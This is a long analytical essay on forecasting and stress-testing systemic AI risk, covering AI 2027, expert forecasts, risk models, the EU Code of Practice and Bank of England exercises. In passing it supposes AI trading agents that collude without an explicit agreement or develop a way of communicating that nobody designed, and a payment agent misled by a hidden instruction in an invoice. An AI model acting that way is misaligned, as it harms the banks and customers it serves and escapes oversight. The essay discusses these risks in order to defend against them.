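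Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate behind this change because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and finds that the gap is growing. Both could be right, since METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and Naam is writing about messier ones. The story, however, depends on AI doing whole research jobs, including the messy parts.

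All the graded claims concern how capable AI becomes, how much computing power it uses and how much money it earns. Grading them does not test the endings, and it provides little evidence about how a failure would spread between institutions.

### Do vivid stories mislead?

People tend to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, a bias psychologists call the availability heuristic. A detailed story supplies a memorable example, yet every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten events, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from those before it, the chance that all ten happen is 11 per cent. There is some sign that readers of *AI 2027* made this mistake. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know when such AI would arrive.

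Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that telling the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Writing a scenario can also make an outcome seem less likely, if the writer cannot find a believable path to it. And because the authors made concrete claims, people can later see who was right. The error in their graph supports this reply, since a vaguer document would not have included a curve that could be corrected.

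The reply is a good defence of writing such stories, but it does not help a reader judge how likely a story is. A story can show which assumptions an outcome needs. Someone then has to estimate separately how likely each assumption is, or at least write a rival story that starts from different assumptions.

### Contrasting futures

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Even two settings for each of these five factors would give 32 combinations, so choosing five scenarios required judgement. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable systems are widely available and hard to control. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a few companies control narrower systems that replace many workers. The others are "AI 'Wild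 West'", "Advanced AI on a knife edge" and "AI Disappoints".

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* uses a single axis, the pace of progress, which may stall, slow, continue or accelerate. That makes the scenarios easy to compare, but it leaves out much of what matters for systemic risk. Even if progress stalled, every hospital in a country might still come to depend on the same model. The British axes for ownership and use come closer to covering this kind of dependence.

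Neither set attaches probabilities to its scenarios, so both are open to Schneider's objection about emissions scenarios. Events can still rule a scenario out. Progress since 2023 has exceeded the modest capabilities in "AI Disappoints", although the economic benefits could still disappoint people.

Scenarios can also help analysts find risks they had not thought of. Darius and colleagues worked through one scenario about an electricity grid run by AI agents and another about social welfare. On the grid, trading agents might herd, collude without an explicit agreement, or make prices chaotic by following different strategies. They might also develop a way of communicating that nobody designed. In the welfare scenario, interacting agents end up scoring citizens even though nobody set out to create a scoring system.

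Darius and colleagues combined these risks with others from the literature into a taxonomy that designers can use as a checklist. A checklist helps most with risks that are easy to overlook when testing one agent at a time, but it does not show which risks are likely. They also stress that risks depend on their setting, so a list drawn up for power grids may miss the ones that matter in hospitals.

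### Asking experts about one step at a time

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that assessing risk requires both scenarios and numerical estimates. They define a risk model as a set of scenarios that trace harm step by step from its source, with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. AI developers mostly publish test scores for their models' capabilities, which are only an input to these estimates. A high score on a hacking test does not show who would use the model for an attack, or whether the target's defences would stop it.

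Engineers' standard tools for laying out the steps include fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a trigger and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. In an event tree for the faulty fraud-screening model M, the first branch might be whether engineers notice the fault within an hour, and the next whether the banks can switch to a standby.

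With no record of past failures, analysts ask experts to estimate the probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group. Asking about something concrete also helps. In a 2025 study that Touzet and colleagues describe, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly hard tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of difficulty, he asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack.

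Experts also need practice in judging how little they know. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. For one question about programming contests, readers could have given a range as wide as 0 to 100, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be.

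### Three uncertain steps

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the chance that, within a year, an attacker uses an AI agent to stop a country's card payments for a day. A formula that Touzet and colleagues cite breaks the event into three steps: the capability exists, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. The figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
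| An AI agent capable of the attack exists | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| If so, an attacker tries it | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| If so, the attack stops payments for a day | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% | 6.5% |

No row looks unreasonably vague, but the result runs from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 15, a 324-fold range. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, as in the chain from emissions to bank losses. If each row also gives a 90 per cent range, the 90 per cent range for the result would be about 0.07 to 2 per cent, still a 30-fold range.

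A regulator willing to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance could not tell from this range whether the risk was acceptable. The calculation would still show where better evidence would help most. Knowing the first step's probability exactly would narrow the 30-fold range to about 22-fold, while knowing either of the others exactly would narrow it to about 13-fold. A realistic test attack on the payment system would therefore be more useful than another test of the AI agent's capabilities.

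Using the central figure of 0.36 per cent would also understate the expected loss. The range stretches much further up than down, so the average chance is about 0.6 per cent. If a day without card payments cost 10 billion euros, the expected loss would be about 60 million euros, not 36 million.

Assumptions about how risks combine can matter even more. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) turned five catastrophe stories, including runaway AI and world war, into growth rates for 19 indicators up to 2075. After any single catastrophe, the simulated world recovered within 25 years. With three to five catastrophes and a modest assumed interaction between them, it moved towards extinction. No historical record exists for estimating that interaction, so the extinction result is best read as a warning that the outcome depends on an untested assumption.

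### Lessons from five industries

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, compared how five industries handle uncertainty. They found that each industry combines probability estimates with fixed checks that apply regardless of how likely an event is.

| Industry | Fixed check | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The core must survive a major coolant leak even if a safety system also fails | Estimating how often the core would suffer damage, across thousands of accident sequences |
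| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ranking hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score a software flaw mainly by how severe it is | Estimating expected losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must withstand a set stress scenario | Estimating the losses on the worst days |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must produce verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

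The nuclear industry shows why both are useful. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study combined fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of accidents. Four years later, several equipment failures and human errors together caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Fixed checks had been poor at predicting such accidents because they covered a short list of severe failures, not the many ways smaller ones could combine. But regulators kept the fixed checks, which do not depend on anyone's estimate of a very small probability.

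Touzet and colleagues conclude that regulators often require risk modelling, that international bodies often set standards for it, and that AI, too, needs both risk estimates and firm guarantees. They consider guarantees hard to give for current AI, because training produces systems whose inner workings even their developers do not fully understand, and they call for research into provably safe AI. Some guarantees are possible without this research. A bank can block an agent from sending payments above a certain size without understanding how the agent works, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend this kind of hard limit for irreversible harm.

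Several AI companies have started to use safety cases, which people sometimes confuse with risk models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and it needs only enough evidence to support that claim. A risk model is meant to cover every important way the system could do harm. For a bank's payment agent, a safety case might include evidence that the agent refused a thousand requests to pay a stranger. A risk model would also have to cover a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice, or an employee who approves payments without reading them.

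Touzet and colleagues recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that people trying to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. The models would help only if the people building them were free to reach an unwelcome result.

### What the EU asks of developers

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those with models that pose systemic risk, in the Act's sense, agree to work through the following steps:

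- They identify the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
- They write scenarios for each risk, and decide for themselves how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them.
- They model each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on those scenarios.
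- They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The answer may be a probability distribution, a score or a position on a risk matrix, and it may be in words.
- They decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that they have set in advance.

The code combines scenarios with estimates, much as Touzet and colleagues advise. But in the system they describe, independent experts audit developers' models and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set, whereas the code leaves the criteria largely to the developer. Letting developers answer in words is reasonable when a numerical estimate would span a 30-fold range, but it makes their answers hard to compare.

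The code also makes each developer responsible for its own models. If two companies' agents are safe separately but dangerous when they interact, both companies could follow the code and miss the problem.

### How good the experts have been

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

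The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

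Todd traces his errors to two causes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by equal amounts, when early scores are more likely to double. A test score that rises from 2 to 4 per cent may next rise to 8 per cent rather than 6.

Forecasts for a single year look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly right. The median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the median forecast for the programming test in the table of *AI 2027* claims was too high, at 88 per cent against an actual 81. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore fair for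 the longer forecasts but too strong for some of the shorter ones.

Nearly all these questions also depend on the overall pace of AI progress. A forecaster who misjudged it would get most of them wrong in the same direction, so ten misses are much weaker evidence of poor judgement than ten misses on unrelated subjects. Experts may likewise underestimate the first step in a risk model, the probability that a capability will exist. In the card payment example, raising that probability from 40 to 80 per cent would double the result.

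Forecasts of the later steps, from capability to harm, have almost no track record. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, but it is easy to be right about the absence of large change for a year or two. Their success gives little reason to trust their forecasts of when such a change would come.

### Six weeks that buy two or three days

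*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model on 30 November 2026. The delay will last at least six weeks. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which the team considers slightly too low.

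The delay probably shrinks so much because research continues in the meantime, which lets Anthropic start the later training run with better methods. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. In the model, more than nine tenths of the six-week delay disappears.

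The team also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one.

| Policy | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The exact figures deserve little trust, because they come from wide distributions and the same forecasting model's predictions had been badly wrong a few weeks earlier. The ranking is more reliable, because a postponed training run delays progress once, while a waiting period delays it again with every new AI model. That would hold even if the forecasting model had the overall pace of progress wrong. The exercise also suggests that a six-week delay may not slow progress by six weeks.

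Delay was also only part of what Anthropic wanted. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its AI systems' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and the model does not estimate how much safer these engineers can make the next system by January.

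## Official stress tests and exercises that include AI

Experts can describe how an AI failure might unfold, but they have to guess how banks, funds and technology suppliers would respond. Authorities can ask those firms directly, or have them rehearse their response. Much of this work has been done in Britain, where politicians and officials disagree about whether there is enough of it.

### "Wait and see"

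The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described four ways in which AI could threaten the financial system. Banks and insurers might misjudge the same risks because they use the same flawed model. Trading systems might all sell at once, or learn that crises are profitable and help to cause them. An outage at one of the few AI suppliers might stop payments at many banks. Criminals might use AI to attack the system. The Bank planned to monitor these risks through surveys, its supervisors and a forum with the industry.

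In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee accused both regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

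In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that regulators were taking a wait-and-see approach. The Treasury and the FCA also rejected it, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026). Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenarios are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank was writing scenarios of how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy, to inform its broader stress tests. It was also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests and, with authorities abroad, developing simulations of AI trading agents. She did not promise the separate AI stress test that the committee had asked for.

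The Bank was doing more than waiting, but only the simulations concerned shocks triggered by automated systems, and a simulation run by central banks does not prepare firms for such a shock. CNA reported that Hillier thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and that she criticised the Treasury more sharply. The Treasury can designate technology companies as critical third parties, which brings them under financial regulators' oversight, but it had not yet designated any and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. This oversight could give supervisors the information they need from suppliers to run a test.

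The table sorts the British work by the danger it addresses.

| Danger | Exercise | Who takes part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash in AI shares | Scenario by Bank of England staff | Bank staff only | Result published in July 2026 |
| A global recession that includes a fall in AI valuations | Private-markets exercise | 46 banks, investors and fund managers | Under way, final report due in the first half of 2027 |
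| Failure of a cloud provider or other supplier | Cyber and operational resilience test | Systemically important firms that volunteer | Under way, findings due in summer 2027 |
| AI agents trading alike | Project Logos | Central banks, using simulated fund managers | Announced in June 2026 |
| AI turmoil as the main subject | Next system-wide exercise | Not decided | One option under discussion |

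### A crash in AI shares

In July 2026 the Bank of England published a scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI's profits. American share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 per cent. About half of that fall comes from companies' higher borrowing costs and 36 per cent from lower share prices, so a country with few AI companies on its stock exchange could still suffer considerably.

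Bank staff compared the economic damage with the scenarios in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress tests, rather than asking British banks to calculate their losses. Those scenarios were at least as severe, and the banks had survived them. American banks also passed the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, which assumed an even larger fall in share prices.

This shortcut works well if a bank's losses depend mainly on how deep the recession is, but less well if they depend on who borrowed the money. A bank that had lent heavily against data centres could do badly even in a mild recession. The Bank acknowledges that firms may not know the full extent of their exposure to AI companies. Those companies' borrowing is also growing so quickly that a reassuring result from July could soon be out of date. In the scenario, the markets for American and British government bonds kept working well, and the Bank says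 the consequences could have been more serious if they had come under pressure.

In its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), the Bank of England asks firms what they would do in a five-year global recession. Private markets finance companies outside public exchanges, mainly through private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to them. In the scenario, which the Bank sent to participants in June, supplies of technology hardware are disrupted and energy prices jump, according to the Bank's summary. The British economy shrinks by 4 per cent and interest rates reach 7 per cent, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Bank of England reveals stress test for private markets* (2026). The scenario also includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI's development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing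 AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

The fund managers gave the Bank details of more than 520 British companies that they own or lend to. The typical company's net debt is about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If that debt has a floating rate, each extra percentage point of interest takes another 6 per cent of those earnings. With the central bank's rate at 7 per cent and a lender's margin of, say, 5 points, interest would take 72 per cent of earnings. Half of the private loans also fall due by 2030, when the scenario ends, so many companies would have to refinance during the slump.

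The Bank will collect and combine firms' planned responses in two rounds, as it did in its 2023–24 exercise. AIMA, the investment managers' trade body, says the exercise does not judge individual firms, so none can pass or fail. AIMA also said the Bank intended to publish initial findings in the third quarter of 2026, but participants were still finishing the first round in late October.

The results will not show how much of the damage comes from AI, because the scenario combines the fall in AI valuations with an energy shock and higher interest rates. To find out, the Bank would have to run the scenario again with AI valuations unchanged. An exercise devoted to AI could do this, but nobody has committed to one. One person familiar with the matter told Claims Journal that AI turmoil is among the options for the next system-wide exercise. Two others said the Bank had not decided and had other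 options.

### An attack or an outage

The Bank's July report also contains three scenarios for AI-assisted hacking. In the best case, defenders use AI to fix flaws in their software faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle case, large banks protect themselves, but an attack on a shared supplier or a telecoms network disrupts many of them at once. In the worst case, attackers get hold of much stronger AI, known but unrepaired flaws pile up, and disruption spreads through payments and trading. The report assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and no firm has had to show that it would survive them.

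In all three cases, firms have to repair software much more often, and hurried repairs can cause outages. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Suppose a bank can safely test and install 300 repairs a month. It keeps up if AI tools reveal 250 flaws a month, but if they reveal 400, it has 1,200 unrepaired flaws after a year unless it cuts back on testing. A supervisor could ask banks how many repairs they can handle each month and compare that with the number each scenario would require.

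A well-capitalised bank still cannot make payments if its computers are down. In *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, explained that it at first relied mainly on rebuilding banks' capital and testing it every year. The committee has since had to prepare for a wider range of shocks.

The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes a 2022 outage test in which providers and users of a retail payments system modelled an incident that corrupted its data. One lesson was that banks should plan to limit the harm, for example by giving customers credit, as well as look for another way to deliver the payments. The committee then revised its impact tolerance for payments, the most disruption it is prepared to accept, which is the closest these tests come to a pass mark.

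The 2024 test covered services that financial firms provide to each other, and showed that firms need to better understand what happens when they disconnect from shared infrastructure. A bank that disconnects from a compromised payment system protects itself but may leave its customers' payments incomplete.

The 2026 test, which began in April, covers the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The Bank has aligned it with SIMEX26, the latest in a series of industry-wide simulations in which firms and authorities rehearse their response. The previous one, described in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), involved an infrastructure failure serious enough to require a total shutdown. Even a cloud failure that has nothing to do with AI could cut off any AI model that runs on the provider's computers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks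 as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider.

Tests of attacks that use AI are less advanced. By April 2026 an industry group had published two such scenarios for firms to use in their own tests, but in July the Bank was still working to add AI scenarios to its official tests. Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that Breeden wants supervisors to test disruption at many firms at once. That would be an improvement, because a bank that tests itself alone may assume that its supplier's engineers will be available, when during a wider disruption every other customer would need them too.

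The IMF has emphasised shared suppliers as a route by which AI-enabled attacks could spread. The ECB's reverse stress test in 2026 did not measure losses from cyberattacks. In November of that year, the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). In the United States, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks in April to discuss the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

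### Agents that trade alike, and ways to stop them

Official work on AI agents that trade alike is still limited to simulation, mainly through Project Logos. There may be little to test at real firms yet, since few let AI agents trade on their own. But officials are already discussing what to do if such agents cause a crash.

In her speech *Agents of change* (2026) at the ECB's Sintra forum in June, Breeden said that regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the behaviour of AI agents, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Computer Weekly reports that she also doubted whether firms could rely on a guarantee of human oversight. Euronext reports that the Bank of England is considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

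Circuit breakers and kill switches are often mentioned together, but they can work quite differently. A circuit breaker typically halts all trading once prices have moved too far, whereas a kill switch can turn off a single system. To use that kind of kill switch, the authorities have to know which system is at fault. If a hundred agents that are working properly all sell because they reached the same conclusion from the same news, there is no faulty system to turn off, and only a general halt would stop them.

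Adrian (2026), in a contribution to the same forum, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Private loans are seldom traded, so trouble is more likely to appear when investors ask a fund for their money back. Some funds can limit withdrawals, which works much like a circuit breaker. In the Bank's exercise, just under a quarter of British private credit is in funds that let investors withdraw at set times, typically every three months.

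Agents that expect a halt might also sell before it begins, which would make the fall steeper. A simulation could test this by running the same crash without a halt, with a halt the agents do not expect, and with one they do. If the halt reduced the fall even when agents expected it, the case for introducing it would be much stronger.

A kill switch can also cause the kind of outage that other tests are meant to prevent. If the authorities turned off the fraud-screening model M, ten banks would lose their screening at the same time. The Bank's July report lists the precautionary shutdown of a shared service as one way disruption could spread. Regulators should therefore find out whether banks can work without a model before relying on a kill switch for it.

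### Beyond the banks

Most of these exercises test whether the financial system would survive an AI shock. The Bank's private-markets exercise also tests whether British companies could still raise money. None of the exercises in the table tests whether an AI developer could keep its models running if investors stopped funding it.

This omission matters to banks as well. Suppose AI shares crash and a developer runs out of money and closes. A bank may have enough capital to absorb its losses on the shares and loans, and may have shown that it can manage for three days without the developer's model. It could pass both the capital test and the outage test and still be in trouble, because neither covers losing the model permanently during a recession. The Bank of England is particularly concerned that several weaknesses could cause harm at the same time, so a test that combined a crash with the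 loss of a supplier would be a natural next step.

Bank supervisors also have good reason to focus mainly on how other sectors affect finance. A power cut matters to them because it can stop payments or leave companies unable to repay loans. A hospital that loses its AI systems for a week may cause great harm without weakening any bank, and its regulator has no equivalent of a capital requirement that it could raise in response.

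The Bank's ideas for recovering from cyberattacks suggest that spare capacity could take the place of capital. One idea is a stand-in facility that delivers a minimum level of service while the main system is down. Breeden has also suggested that one bank might take over another's basic functions. Hospitals and power grids could build spare capacity too. But it costs money all the time and is rarely needed, so organisations are unlikely to build enough unless somebody requires it or pays for it.

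The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that countries, including China, should cooperate to test new AI models before and after release, Milliken and Seers report. Such tests could reveal a dangerous model, but they would not show whether its developer was financially sound or whether its users could manage without it.

### Asking insurers what a disaster would cost

Many organisations that cannot hold large reserves against a disaster buy insurance instead. Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there is almost no record of losses from AI disasters. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government ask insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism.

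After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and as part of the exercise they estimate what a detailed scenario would cost them. Participation became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant firms respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore its service.

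Each insurer works out its claims and who would pay them. If the claims came to $500 million and the insurer had to pay the first $100 million plus 20 per cent of the rest, it would pay $180 million and the government $320 million. An outside organisation collects the figures and passes them to the Treasury in anonymous, combined form. Insurers do not pass or fail. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

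Carpenter and colleagues expect several benefits from doing the same for AI. Writing the scenarios would make officials think about precautions, some of which they could take at once. Insurers would bring expertise in estimating losses, which ordinary war games lack. It would also be cheap, since the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The main objection is that AI disasters may be too varied and large for the method. One failure could set off others around the world, whereas the terrorism scenarios cover a few places and a limited set of losses. Carpenter and colleagues reply that an AI-assisted cyberattack would damage many of the same things as any other cyberattack, so insurers could reuse much of what they know. This argument is convincing for familiar kinds of damage but much less so for a failure that spreads between AI agents in a new way.

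They also point out that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet it has a thriving insurance market today. But the government had shared insurers' losses for well over a decade before it began collecting these data, so the history is better evidence for sharing losses than for the annual exercise.

Critics may also fear that official disaster scenarios would spread panic and hold back innovation. Carpenter and colleagues think the discipline of insurance would have the opposite effect, by giving less weight to implausible disasters. That seems doubtful, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers only estimate its cost, which they can do carefully even for a disaster that is almost impossible.

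The insurers' estimates may also not be fully independent, even though many companies take part. More than 700 did in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. But the analytics firm Moody's is developing a tool to sort losses into the Treasury's categories. If most insurers used it, an error in the tool could affect hundreds of estimates.

Another problem is that insurers know most about the losses they cover. If a hospital's policy excludes AI failures, its losses might not appear in the total, so a low total could mean either that the disaster would do little damage or that hardly anyone was insured against it. The Treasury could reduce this problem by also asking insurers which losses in the scenario their policies exclude.
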